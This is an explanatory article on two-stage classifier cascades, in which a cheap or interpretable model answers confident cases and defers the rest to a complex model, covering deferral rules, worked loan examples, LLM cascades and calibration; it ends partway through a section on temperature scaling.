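# Two-stage classifiers: a simple model first, a complex model for the cases it is unsure about

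## What a two-stage classifier is and why people build one

A two-stage classifier uses two prediction models in sequence. Every case goes first to a simple model that takes little compute to run. If that model's confidence in its prediction is high enough, the prediction is final. Otherwise, the case goes to a larger model, which makes the final prediction. This arrangement is also called a *cascade*, a term that covers longer chains of models too. Engineers have built cascades to read handwritten digits, find faces in photographs and, more recently, cut the cost of running large language models.

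A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort loan applicants into "will repay" and "will default", or pictures of digits into the ten numerals. It learns to do this from examples with known answers. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and return the class with the highest one. That top probability is the model's *confidence*, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right, though this estimate can be wrong, sometimes badly.

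An *interpretable model* is small and simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each prediction. Examples include a list of three if-then rules and a shallow decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a few "leaves", each holding an answer. There is no agreed test for whether a model is interpretable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tries to supply one, but describes the formal conditions as an open question. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that an all-purpose definition can exist, because what people can follow depends on the field. For tables of data, though, small size is a usable measure, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

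The opposite of an interpretable model is a *black box*. Rudin uses the term both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for a function that its owner keeps secret.

### One patient, two models

Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, gives a cascade for diagnosing heart disease whose first stage anyone can run by hand. It has three rules, learned from a public dataset of patients:

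- If the patient is under 35 and has a maximum heart rate of at least 178, predict heart disease.
- If serum cholesterol is at least 234, the "thal" test code is not 3 and the vessel count is at least one, predict heart disease.
- Otherwise, if the patient is over 40 and the chest pain is not of type 4, predict no heart disease.

Everyone else goes to a black box.

For a 52-year-old with cholesterol of 210 and type 2 chest pain, neither disease rule applies, the first because of age and the second because of cholesterol. The last rule does apply, so the cascade returns "no heart disease" without running the black box. If the chest pain were type 4 instead, no rule would apply, and the system would return the black box's prediction.

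Passing a case on like this is called *deferral*, and the model that receives it is the *fallback model*. The *deferral rate* is the share of cases that the fallback model answers. Wang introduced the complementary measure, *transparency*, which is the share that the interpretable model answers. If the three rules classify 70 of every 100 patients, transparency is 0.7 and the deferral rate is 0.3.

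Both figures depend on the population as well as the system. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) points out that the only practical way to estimate transparency is to count how many cases the interpretable part handles. A clinic with younger patients would get a different number from the same three rules. Transparency also doesn't measure accuracy, since a system can be 90% transparent and still misclassify cases using rules that anyone can read.

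### Cheaper, or easier to read

People build cascades for two reasons, which the literature tends to run together.

One reason is to save computation. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, a Google Research study, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) state the aim as accuracy comparable to a single model's with less computation on average. Every case goes through the first model, and deferred cases also go through the second. If the models use $c_1$ and $c_2$ units of computation per case and the first defers a fraction $d$ of cases, the average is $c_1 + d\,c_2$. If the first model uses a tenth as much computation as the second and defers 30% of cases, the cascade uses 40% of what the large model alone would. But if the first model uses half as much and defers 60%, the cascade uses 110%, and it would be better to run the large model alone. For this purpose, the first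 model has to use little computation and be right often enough on the cases it keeps, but nobody needs to understand how it works.

The other reason is readability, which requires the first model to be interpretable. Wang considers an organisation that has already chosen a black box because it predicts better, but still wants real reasons for as many decisions as possible. When a rule in the first model decides a case, that rule is the real reason for the decision. The more common approach is to fit a second model that approximates the black box and present the approximation as an explanation. Rudin objects that an explanation that is correct 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of cases, and the person relying on it cannot tell which ones. The cases a cascade defers to the black box remain as opaque as before.

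Some designs both save computation and make decisions transparent. Wang notes that rules save computation and also need fewer inputs, which matters when the inputs are medical tests that must be paid for. Many other designs serve only one of these purposes. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys cascades in which a small language model answers first and a larger one takes over when the first response seems poor. This lowers the cost, but nobody can trace how either model reached its answer, so the cascade offers no transparency, however rarely it uses the larger model.

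*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) is the reverse case. It places a few small decision trees in front of XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many trees, so that people can read most of the decisions. There is little computing time to save, because XGBoost is already quick on an ordinary computer, and the training procedure adds work by refitting the fallback model along the way.

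People who build a cascade for readability assume that the black box is more accurate than a readable model, which Rudin disputes. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs and is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. When simple rules are as accurate as the black box, they should be used alone, and a cascade is pointless. Yet Rudin and the three other researchers behind the defer trees accept that on some datasets, mostly the less noisy ones, a large ensemble is still more accurate than the best small tree. A cascade built for readability is useful on those datasets. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising, which leaves saving resources as the only reason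 to build a cascade for them.

### From the reject option to readable rules

The idea of a classifier that can reject an input instead of labeling it is nearly seventy years old. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a machine for reading characters blurred by poor printing or electrical noise, with one output channel for each character and another for rejection. The aim was to minimize errors at a given rejection rate, and the solution is to reject a character when its most probable reading is not probable enough. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. A reject option alone does not specify what happens to the rejected character.

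A classifier that can reject cases becomes a cascade when a second classifier handles the cases it rejects. Pudil, Novovicova and colleagues (1992), in *Multistage pattern recognition with reject option*, derived upper bounds on how much the later stage's measurements can cost before a single-stage system becomes the better choice. The name "cascade" came a few years later. Kaynak and Alpaydin (1997), in *Multistage classification by cascaded classifiers*, used a small neural network to learn the "rule" and a nearest-neighbour classifier to handle the "exceptions". A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a case by looking up the most similar stored examples.

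In a follow-up, *Cascading Classifiers*, Alpaydin and Kaynak (1998) replaced the neural network with a linear model and tested the pair on 1,797 handwritten digits from people whose writing was not in the training data. Even with a confidence threshold of 0.99, the linear model classified 82% of the digits itself and passed only 18% to the slow nearest-neighbour search. That search stored just the 7% of training cases that the linear model had been unsure about. The cascade therefore needed about 1.3% of the distance computations that nearest-neighbour search alone would take, and it was much more accurate than the linear model alone. Despite the word "rule", its purpose was speed rather than interpretability, since people can't readily interpret a linear model that weighs 64 pixel values for each of ten digits.

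*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) took an existing idea much further, though its face detector is often credited as the first cascading classifier. The paper cites an earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues, in which a fast network screened the image for a slower one. The Viola-Jones detector slides a small window across a picture and classifies each patch as face or not-face, in up to 38 stages with 6,061 features (simple comparisons of brightness between rectangles). Almost all patches in a photograph are not faces, and the early stages reject most of these, so the detector computes only 10 features per patch on average. It ran about 15 times faster than Rowley's.

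Each stage of this detector can reject a patch for good, but even a patch that clearly looks like a face must pass all 38 stages to count as one. Because a rejected face is never checked again, Viola and Jones set the thresholds to lose almost no faces, even though this allowed many false alarms. One two-feature stage kept every face in a validation set while letting through 40% of the non-faces. Its two features are easy to interpret. One measures whether the eyes are darker than the upper cheeks, and the other whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose. This readability was a by-product, and the later stages, which use hundreds of features, lack it.

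Wang's 2019 paper put an interpretable model in front of any black box and aimed to maximise the share of decisions that people could read. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) did the same with linear models as well as rules.

### Four kinds of gate

The *gate* decides whether the simple model answers a case or passes it to the complex model. The four main gate designs differ in how much a person can find out afterwards about why a case was passed on. This is separate from whether the answers are readable.

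The simplest deferral rule is a confidence threshold. The program runs the first model and stops if its top probability exceeds a preset value. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second model. A case might be deferred, for example, because its top probability was 0.87 and the threshold was 0.90. How easily someone can trace that probability depends on the model that produced it. In a shallow tree, it may simply be the share of training cases in a leaf that had the majority label, and the path to the leaf identifies those cases. In a neural network, it is computed from thousands of weights and is harder to trace.

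If the simple model is a set of rules, a case that fits no rule can go to the fallback, so the rules serve as both model and gate, as Ferry and colleagues observe. A clerk could check the second heart patient above against each rule and write down which condition failed. It is harder to say why training left such patients without a rule. Wang's procedure scores a set of rules by the errors of the whole cascade and adds a penalty for every extra rule. So a gap may mean that no short rule matched the black box there, or that a decent rule existed but did not improve the score enough to offset its penalty.

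A decision tree can specify which cases go on to the next model. Heile and colleagues let each leaf hold either a class or the instruction "defer", so the reason for deferring a case is the set of conditions it met to reach that leaf. One of their examples has two trees in a row with 13 leaves between them. Two leaves in the first tree lead to the second tree, and three leaves in the second lead to XGBoost. At most six combinations of conditions can therefore send a case to the opaque model, few enough to write out in a short list.

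The last design is a separately trained gate, a third model that only predicts whether deferring is worthwhile. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that such gates can beat a plain threshold when, for instance, the fallback model is a specialist that does well on only some of the inputs (the next section gives the formula for the best possible rule). A gate usually makes the system harder to interpret. With a neural gate in front of a rule list, people can follow how the list reached each of its answers, but they can't tell why one applicant was sent to the list and another to the black box. A small tree could serve as the gate instead, though it would probably be less accurate.

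### Routers, ensembles and people

A router also chooses between models, but it chooses before any of them has answered. In the usual design, as *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes it, the router picks one model based on the query and commits to it without seeing its response. A cascade decides after the first model has made an attempt, so it always has to run that model. Some systems combine the two approaches. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proposes one that routes a query to some model and keeps rerouting until an answer is good enough. Rule-based cascades also resemble routers. Ferry and colleagues define theirs as a region of inputs that goes to the simple model while the rest goes to the complex one, which would describe a router equally well. They count as cascades here because checking a case against the rules is already running the first model.

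An ensemble runs all its models on every case and combines the results, for example by vote. This saves no computation, but it can correct a mistake that one model makes with high confidence. A cascade cannot correct a confident mistake by its first model, because it runs the second model only when the first is unsure. Viola and Jones combined the two approaches by taking the majority vote of three complete cascades. At ten false detections, this raised the share of faces found from 76.1% to 81.1%, but took roughly three times the computation.

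Deferring to a human is mathematically nearly the same as deferring to a larger model. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that their two-model objective is a special case of one from research on learning to defer to an expert. The practical difference is that a human can use information the first model didn't have, while a larger model given the same record as the smaller one cannot. For example, Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to weigh that separately.

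## How a confidence threshold decides which model answers

With a confidence threshold, the simplest of the four gates, the cascade returns the first model's top class for a case $x$ if that class's probability, $\max_y p^{(1)}_y(x)$, exceeds a preset value $t$. Otherwise it returns the fallback's top class, however low the fallback's confidence. A longer cascade repeats the test at every model except the last, and each test can have its own threshold.

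Engineers like this rule because they don't have to retrain either model, and they can change how often the large model runs by adjusting $t$. But the rule uses no information about the large model, so it would defer the same cases whether that model was excellent or guessed at random. Jitkrittum and colleagues set out to explain why the rule works so well anyway, and when it fails.

### The price of a deferral

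To say which cases a gate ought to defer, one needs a score for the whole cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues use this one, which they call the risk:

$$R = P(\text{kept and first model wrong}) + P(\text{deferred and fallback wrong}) + c \cdot P(\text{deferred})$$

The first two terms add up to the cascade's error rate. The last term adds a penalty $c$ for each use of the fallback, measured in errors. With $c = 0.05$, twenty deferrals count as much as one wrong answer. The penalty represents the fallback's computation in a cascade built to save computation, but it can represent the drawback of an opaque decision in one built for readability. In that case, 0.05 means that the organisation would accept one extra error to keep twenty decisions readable.

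The best possible rule follows in a few lines. The risk is an average over cases, and the choice made for one case doesn't affect any other, so a gate can minimise it one case at a time. Write $\eta_1(x)$ for the true probability that the first model's answer to $x$ is right, and $\eta_2(x)$ for the same probability for the fallback. Keeping the case costs $1 - \eta_1(x)$ in expected errors. Deferring it costs $1 - \eta_2(x) + c$. Deferring is cheaper exactly when

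$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c.$$

The gate should defer a case when the fallback's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than $c$, the penalty for deferring. A wrong choice increases the expected loss by the gap between that difference and $c$, so mistakes on borderline cases do little harm. If the fallback is 6 percentage points more likely to be right and $c$ is 5 points, keeping the case with the first model adds the equivalent of a hundredth of an error.

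An organisation that cannot choose a value for $c$ can cap the deferral rate instead. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every cap corresponds to some value of $c$, so the same rule applies. The true probabilities are unknown, so any real gate has to estimate them, and a threshold uses only an estimate of $\eta_1$.

### Ten thousand loan applications

In a hypothetical example, a lender tests a simple and a complex model on 10,000 past applications with known outcomes, then sorts the applications into three bands by the simple model's confidence.

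| Simple model's confidence | Applications | Simple model right | Complex model right | Errors removed by deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 0.95) | 5,000 | 97% | 97.5% | 25 |
| Middle (0.80 to 0.95) | 3,000 | 88% | 91% | 90 |
| Low (0.80 or less) | 2,000 | 65% | 80% | 300 |

The simple model alone makes 150 + 360 + 700 = 1,210 errors, and the complex model alone makes 125 + 270 + 400 = 795. A threshold of 0.80 sends only the low-confidence band to the complex model and results in 910 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.95 also sends the middle band and reduces the total to 820.

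Suppose the lender sets $c = 0.05$. The complex model is 15 points better in the low band, which is well above the price, but only 3 points better in the middle band and half a point better in the high band. So the lender should defer the low band and nothing else. The risk formula agrees:

- Defer nothing: 0.121.
- Defer the low band: 0.091 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.101.
- Defer the low and middle bands: 0.082 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.107.
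- Defer everything: 0.0795 + 0.05 = 0.1295.

At this value of $c$, sending every application to the complex model is worse than never using it. If $c$ fell to 0.02, deferring the middle band would also be worthwhile. Deferring the high band is worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.005, because it takes 200 deferrals there to remove one error.

The same numbers give the *deferral curve*, which plots the cascade's error rate against the share of cases it defers. The error rate falls steeply from 12.1% with no deferral to 9.1% at a deferral rate of 20%, then more gently to 8.2% at 50%, and is almost flat from there to 7.95% at 100%. The steepness of each stretch is the complex model's advantage in that band, so if a deferral is justified only by an advantage of at least $c$, the cascade should defer cases until the curve's steepness drops below $c$. A gate that picked cases at random would trace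 a straight line between the two ends, with 11.3% errors at a deferral rate of 20%. The gap between the line and the curve is the reduction in errors from using the confidence score to choose which cases to defer.

Deferring half of the applications to the complex model removes 390 of the 415 errors that it could remove. This is the basic argument for a cascade, and it holds only if the complex model's advantage is concentrated in cases where the simple model has low confidence.

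### Deferral curves in practice

People usually choose a threshold by sweeping, which means trying a range of values and comparing the results. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automatic scoring in education, tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose the cheapest one that kept kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. For a pair of Claude models, this cut the cost by 76% compared with always using the large one. The measured loss in kappa was 0.017, but the confidence interval extended to 0.039, almost twice the tolerance. A threshold that passes on a test sample can still miss the target in use, so some methods put a guarantee on the choice. Sweeping is less necessary when the costs are known. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that the threshold then follows from the cost of a wrong verdict relative to the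 cost of deferring.

In the loan example every extra deferral removes errors, but in real systems accuracy can rise and then fall as more cases are deferred. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, paired a language model of 1 billion parameters with one of 12 billion on 250 school mathematics problems. Their gate drew ten answers from the small model and deferred to the large one when the answers disagreed. The small model alone got 37.2% right and the large one 48.4%. The cascade got 52.8% right when it deferred 56% of the problems, better than either model alone, but only 49.6% when it deferred 89%.

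The decline comes from problems that the small model solved and the large one got wrong. These made up 4.3% of deferred problems at the peak and 8.5% at the higher rate. Deferring makes no difference on easy problems, which both models get right, or on very hard ones, which both get wrong, so it helps mostly on problems in between. But Pishehvar and colleagues found that difficulty alone, measured by the number of steps in the reference solution, was no better than chance at identifying the problems where deferring would help.

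Their gate also added computation. Sampling ten answers from the small model, then calling the large model on the problems passed to it, took 16.7 units of computation per problem, against 12 for calling the large model every time. Sampling five answers instead reduced the total to between 9.8 and 11.6 at equal or better accuracy. A class probability needs no extra computation because the first model produces it along with its prediction.

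*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports accuracy that starts to fall at even lower deferral rates. Its cascades put the most accurate model first, so the later models could help only where their errors differed from the first model's. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20–30% of the items. For another type, every deferral rate tested made accuracy worse.

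Deferring a case corrects the simple model's error only if the complex model gets that case right. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the simple model made 75 errors on one benchmark and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones, so deferral could correct at most 60. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points out that a cascade can beat the complex model alone only by keeping cases that the simple model gets right and the complex model gets wrong. For one simple judge, the best cascade on each test set kept at most 14 such cases.

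### When a threshold is the best possible rule

Thresholding the simple model's chance of being right gives the same deferral curve as the optimal rule if the complex model's advantage shrinks as that chance rises. The loan bands meet this condition, since the complex model's advantage falls from 15 to 3 to 0.5 percentage points as the simple model's accuracy rises from 65% to 88% to 97%.

The threshold is guaranteed to be the best rule if the fallback has the same error rate on every kind of case, because $\eta_2$ is then a constant and subtracting $\eta_1$ from it only reverses the order. In the extreme case, the fallback is always right and the rule reduces to Chow's old rule for rejecting characters. To illustrate this, Jitkrittum and colleagues put a network with only two hidden units in front of an accurate image model on handwritten digits, and the threshold did about as well as the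 more elaborate rules. The error rate doesn't have to be constant, though. The accuracy of the lender's complex model ranges from 80% to 97.5%, and the threshold is still the best rule.

The reasoning above uses the first model's true chance of being right, but in practice the gate has only the model's confidence score. If that score is too high by the same amount for every case, raising the threshold corrects for it. If the score is too high only for some kinds of case, it ranks cases in the wrong order, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

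Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turned the ranking condition into a quantity that one can measure. It uses the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a two-model cascade whose models have accuracies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the accuracy gained over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

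$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

Here $A_1$ is the AUROC of the simple model's confidence for predicting its own correctness, and $A_2$ is the AUROC of the same confidence for predicting the complex model's correctness. In the loan example, $A_1$ is 0.78 and $A_2$ is 0.73. The simple model's term adds 3.0 points of accuracy and the complex model's term subtracts 1.7, leaving 1.3. Much of the confidence score's signal in this example comes from applications that are hard for both models.

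A confidence score can therefore be very good at spotting the first model's errors and still be poor at choosing which cases to defer. Bouchard showed this with simulated scores for language models, holding $A_1$ at 0.9 while making the scores depend increasingly on difficulty shared by all the models. The average gain over random deferral at the first model, which had ranged from 3.2 to 5.7 points across benchmarks, fell to between −1.8 and 2.0 points.

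Real confidence scores seem to cause less trouble than that. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly breaks down a cascade's error rate by how strongly deferral correlates with each model's errors, and reports that in practice the correlation is much weaker for the large model. Although the scores in Bouchard's experiments had an $A_1$ of only 0.63 to 0.80, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. That range covers nine ways of scoring confidence on five benchmarks. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons.

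### Where a threshold defers the wrong cases

A threshold always defers the lowest-confidence cases first. Suppose the lender's complex model were right on just 60% of the low band, perhaps because it was trained on a different kind of borrower. Deferring that band would add 100 errors. The middle band would still be worth deferring if the price were low enough, but any threshold that defers the middle band also defers the low band.

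Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the ranking breaks down, and built an experiment for each.

A confidence threshold can work badly when the fallback model is a specialist. In one experiment, the simple model was a small network, MobileNet V2, trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fallback was a larger network trained on every image from the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the images from the other classes. When that fraction was 100%, the fallback was a generalist and the threshold was hard to improve on. At 4% and 2%, the fallback was close to a pure dog specialist, and the threshold did badly because it often sent the fallback images of other things. A rule that compared the two models' confidence did much better because it sent the fallback mostly dog images. However, that rule is no use in practice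 because it has to run the fallback on every image before it can choose between the models.

**Noisy labels.** This test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with random labels on the training images of 10 or 25 classes. Both models can only guess on those classes. The first model has low confidence there, so the threshold defers the images to the fallback model, which does no better. The same thing happened with a version of ImageNet in which 60% of the labels were noisy, so the effect does not depend on noise that the experimenters injected.

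Under distribution shift, the cascade classifies cases that differ from its training data. The researchers cut the training images from 500 to 50 per class for half or three quarters of the CIFAR-100 classes, then tested on equal numbers of images from every class. The larger network was more accurate on the rare classes, so a good gate would have sent it more of those images, but the small model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones they were.

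The shift in that experiment is a change in how common the classes are. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, damaged the images instead, with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts, and left the threshold at 0.7 throughout. On clean images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their cascade was 92.2% accurate, against 94.1% for the large model alone. What went wrong on damaged images depended on the dataset:

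- With ten classes, the large model held up fairly well. Under mild noise it was still 84% accurate, against 67% for the small one. But the small model's confidence no longer marked out the right images, and the cascade missed about 19 points of accuracy that better deferral could have recovered.
- With 100 classes and severe noise, both models fell below 10%, so no gate could have helped.

Gradual damage is perhaps the most worrying case. When Mitra and colleagues degraded the ten-class images over 30 successive frames, the deferral rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. The cascade used the small model's answer more often as that model became less accurate. The cascade's predictions also changed less from frame to frame, so an engineer who monitored only stability and compute use would have seen both improve.

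### Deferral rules learned from both models' results

The optimal rule needs to know how well the fallback would do, and running the fallback to find out defeats the purpose. One way round this is to run it in advance. Take a few thousand labelled cases that neither model trained on, run both models on all of them, and record for each case

$$z = [\text{fallback right}] - [\text{first model right}],$$

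where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. So $z$ is 1 where deferring would fix an error, −1 where it would cause one and 0 where it would change nothing. Then train a small extra model $g$ to predict $z$ from the first model's output, and defer when $g(x) > c$. The average of $z$ over cases like $x$ is exactly $\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x)$, so a perfect $g$ would reproduce the optimal rule. Once $g$ exists, the fallback runs only on deferred cases.

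Jitkrittum and colleagues call this target Diff-01. They also tried two other targets, the difference between the probabilities that the models give to the true class and the fallback's top probability alone. Their $g$ is a network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Its inputs are the first model's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of its output (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes) and the class it predicts. The predicted class matters for the dog expert because, if the first model's best guess is a spaniel, deferring is likely to help even when that model's confidence is fairly high.

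The learned rules beat the plain threshold in all three experiments. With the dog expert, they gained most at low deferral rates. With noisy labels, they were ahead over a wide range of rates because they learned not to defer images where the first model's confidence was extremely low. With the rare classes, the Diff-01 rule had the clearest advantage, which grew as the training data became more imbalanced. In the control versions, which used a generalist fallback, clean labels or balanced classes, the learned rules gained little or nothing.

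If the fallback's probabilities are already as accurate as possible, predicting them is the same task the first model was trained for, and a small extra network is unlikely to do it better. If the fallback's errors follow no pattern that $g$ can detect, $g$ can do no better than predict a constant, which turns the learned rule back into a threshold.

The main danger is overfitting. When the dog expert's training data included 8% of the non-dog images, it became harder to predict where the expert would do better. The Diff-01 rule then performed very well on its training images but did not generalize to new ones, even though its network was small and had 10,000 images to learn from. Only images that exactly one model classifies correctly are informative, because $z$ is zero when both models are right or both are wrong. A clinic with a few hundred labelled patients might have only a couple of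 dozen informative cases.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a learned rule's risk exceeds the optimum by at most twice the root-mean-square error of $g$, but this bound can be too loose to be useful. If that error were 0.05, the bound would be 0.10, while the best and worst options in the loan example at $c = 0.05$ differ by less than 0.03.

Bouchard's experiments show roughly how well these rules work on ordinary language benchmarks, which were not designed to make the threshold fail. Two of the nine scores used the Diff-01 target. One of them, computed from a numerical summary of the question and answer, beat the best of five plain confidence scores by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks and lost by 0.6 and 1.6 points on the other two. This comparison slightly favors the plain scores because the best of the five was picked in hindsight. The same learned rule did much worse in longer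 cascades. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 4.5 points lower with up to five models than with two. Bouchard attributes this pattern partly to overfitting.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, train a gate by first considering how to reweight the data to suit each model best. The gate defers a case if it is more typical of the data weighted to suit the fallback model than of the data weighted to suit the first model. They report results that are competitive with earlier methods and steadier across different kinds of corrupted data. A user can change the deferral rate without retraining the gate.

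### Predicting whether the fallback will succeed

The rules above use the first model's output to estimate whether the fallback will be right. A more direct approach is to train a separate model to predict this from the case itself.

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, used a cascade of two versions of the language model LLaMA-2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions. They ran the large model once over a set of training questions, sorted the questions into ten bins by how evenly the model spread its probability over the answers, and measured its accuracy in each bin. They then trained a proxy model with 86 million parameters, less than 1% of the small model's size, to predict the accuracy for a question's bin from the text of the question.

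They improved the estimate for the small model too. Besides its final probabilities, they computed the answer it would have given at several intermediate layers, which shows how early it reached its final answer and whether the answer changed along the way. A random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) uses both kinds of evidence to estimate the chance that the small model is wrong *and* the large one right. The cascade defers to the large model when that chance is high enough. "Bi-directional" refers to looking back at the model that has just run and forward to the one that might run next.

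The table compares the bi-directional cascade with a plain threshold that defers 40% of the questions. It shows the share of questions the cascade had to defer in order to exceed the threshold's accuracy, and the estimated reduction in total computation. The last column gives the proxy's AUROC for predicting whether the large model is right.

| Benchmark | Share deferred | Cost saved | Proxy's AUROC |
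|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 15.1% | 42.5% | 0.48 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 30.7% | 15.9% | 0.58 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 31.3% | 14.9% | 0.54 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 29.6% | 17.8% | 0.72 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 34.1% | 10.1% | 0.54 |

Against a threshold that defers 20%, the savings ranged from 5.8% to 29.4%.

The largest saving, 42.5%, came on BoolQ, where the proxy was no better than guessing. Using the small model's intermediate layers alone worked better there than the full bi-directional system, and marginally better on CSQA. The BoolQ saving is therefore evidence for a better way to measure the small model's confidence, but little evidence for forecasting the large model's. The forecast clearly helped on MMLU, where adding it produced most of the improvement over the plain threshold. MMLU mixes many subjects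 and levels, which gives even a tiny proxy some useful information. Warren and Dras also found that replacing the forecast with the large model's real confidence would have further improved results on MMLU and CSQA.

The fallback's internal state may give a better forecast of whether it will answer correctly than a proxy does. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations after it had read a question but before it wrote anything. Using these forecasts to choose among several models matched the best single model on MATH, a set of competition problems, at up to 70% lower cost. That system is a router, but a cascade's gate could use the same kind of forecast, though the fallback would then have to read every question.

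When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of the linear forecast of its success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small non-linear network reached 0.76, so the information was still there. If a strong fallback's few remaining errors were unpredictable, the weaker forecast would matter less than it seems, because a plain confidence threshold is already optimal when the fallback's error rate looks the same on every case.

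## Making the first model's confidence reliable

Nearly every gate described so far relies on the first model's confidence score. Different kinds of model compute this score differently, and it can be unreliable for different reasons.

### Where confidence comes from

Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved that this model is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and there are far more examples than weights. The total also keeps growing as the inputs move away from the training data. If a lender's model gives income a positive weight, an applicant with ten times the highest income in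 the training data will get a probability close to 100%, although the training data included no one like that.

A decision tree's confidence is the majority class's share of the training cases in a leaf, and it is least reliable when the leaf is small. If a leaf holds four past borrowers who all repaid, its confidence is 100%. But if such borrowers repay 80% of the time, all four will repay 41% of the time by chance. Training makes this worse because the algorithm searches many splits for ones that produce pure leaves, so it tends to favor lucky runs. A common correction adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf. Confidence in the four-borrower leaf then drops to 5/6, or 83%, while confidence in a leaf where all 400 borrowers repaid stays above 99%.

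A neural network computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that these probabilities had become less trustworthy, or less well *calibrated*, even as the networks' answers improved. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse on data that differed from the training data.

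A language model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, engineers often average some measure of uncertainty over all the tokens. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but later training by reinforcement learning and reasoning step by step before answering both damage their calibration. Telling the model to be careful doesn't seem to fix this. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) tested asking small models to lower their confidence when uncertain, or to answer "N", and neither instruction reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

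### Measuring calibration error

A model is calibrated if, among the cases where its confidence is 80%, it is right 80% of the time. To measure how far a model is from this, one can sort cases into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For the lender's simple model from the previous section, the numbers might look like this:

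| Band | Share of applications | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| Middle | 30% | 88% | 88% | 0 points |
| Low | 20% | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 points. Most of it comes from the low band, whose cases the lender sends to the second model anyway, so the error has little effect on the cascade.

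A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful for deferral. The simple model is right on 87.9% of all applications. If it assigned every application a confidence of 87.9%, its calibration error would be zero, but the score could not be used to choose which applications to defer.

### Recalibration changes the numbers but not the order

The usual way to fix a badly calibrated network is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number $T$. For a two-class model, this means replacing $z$ with $z/T$. An engineer chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled cases the model has not trained on. Any $T$ above 1 moves all the probabilities towards 50%.

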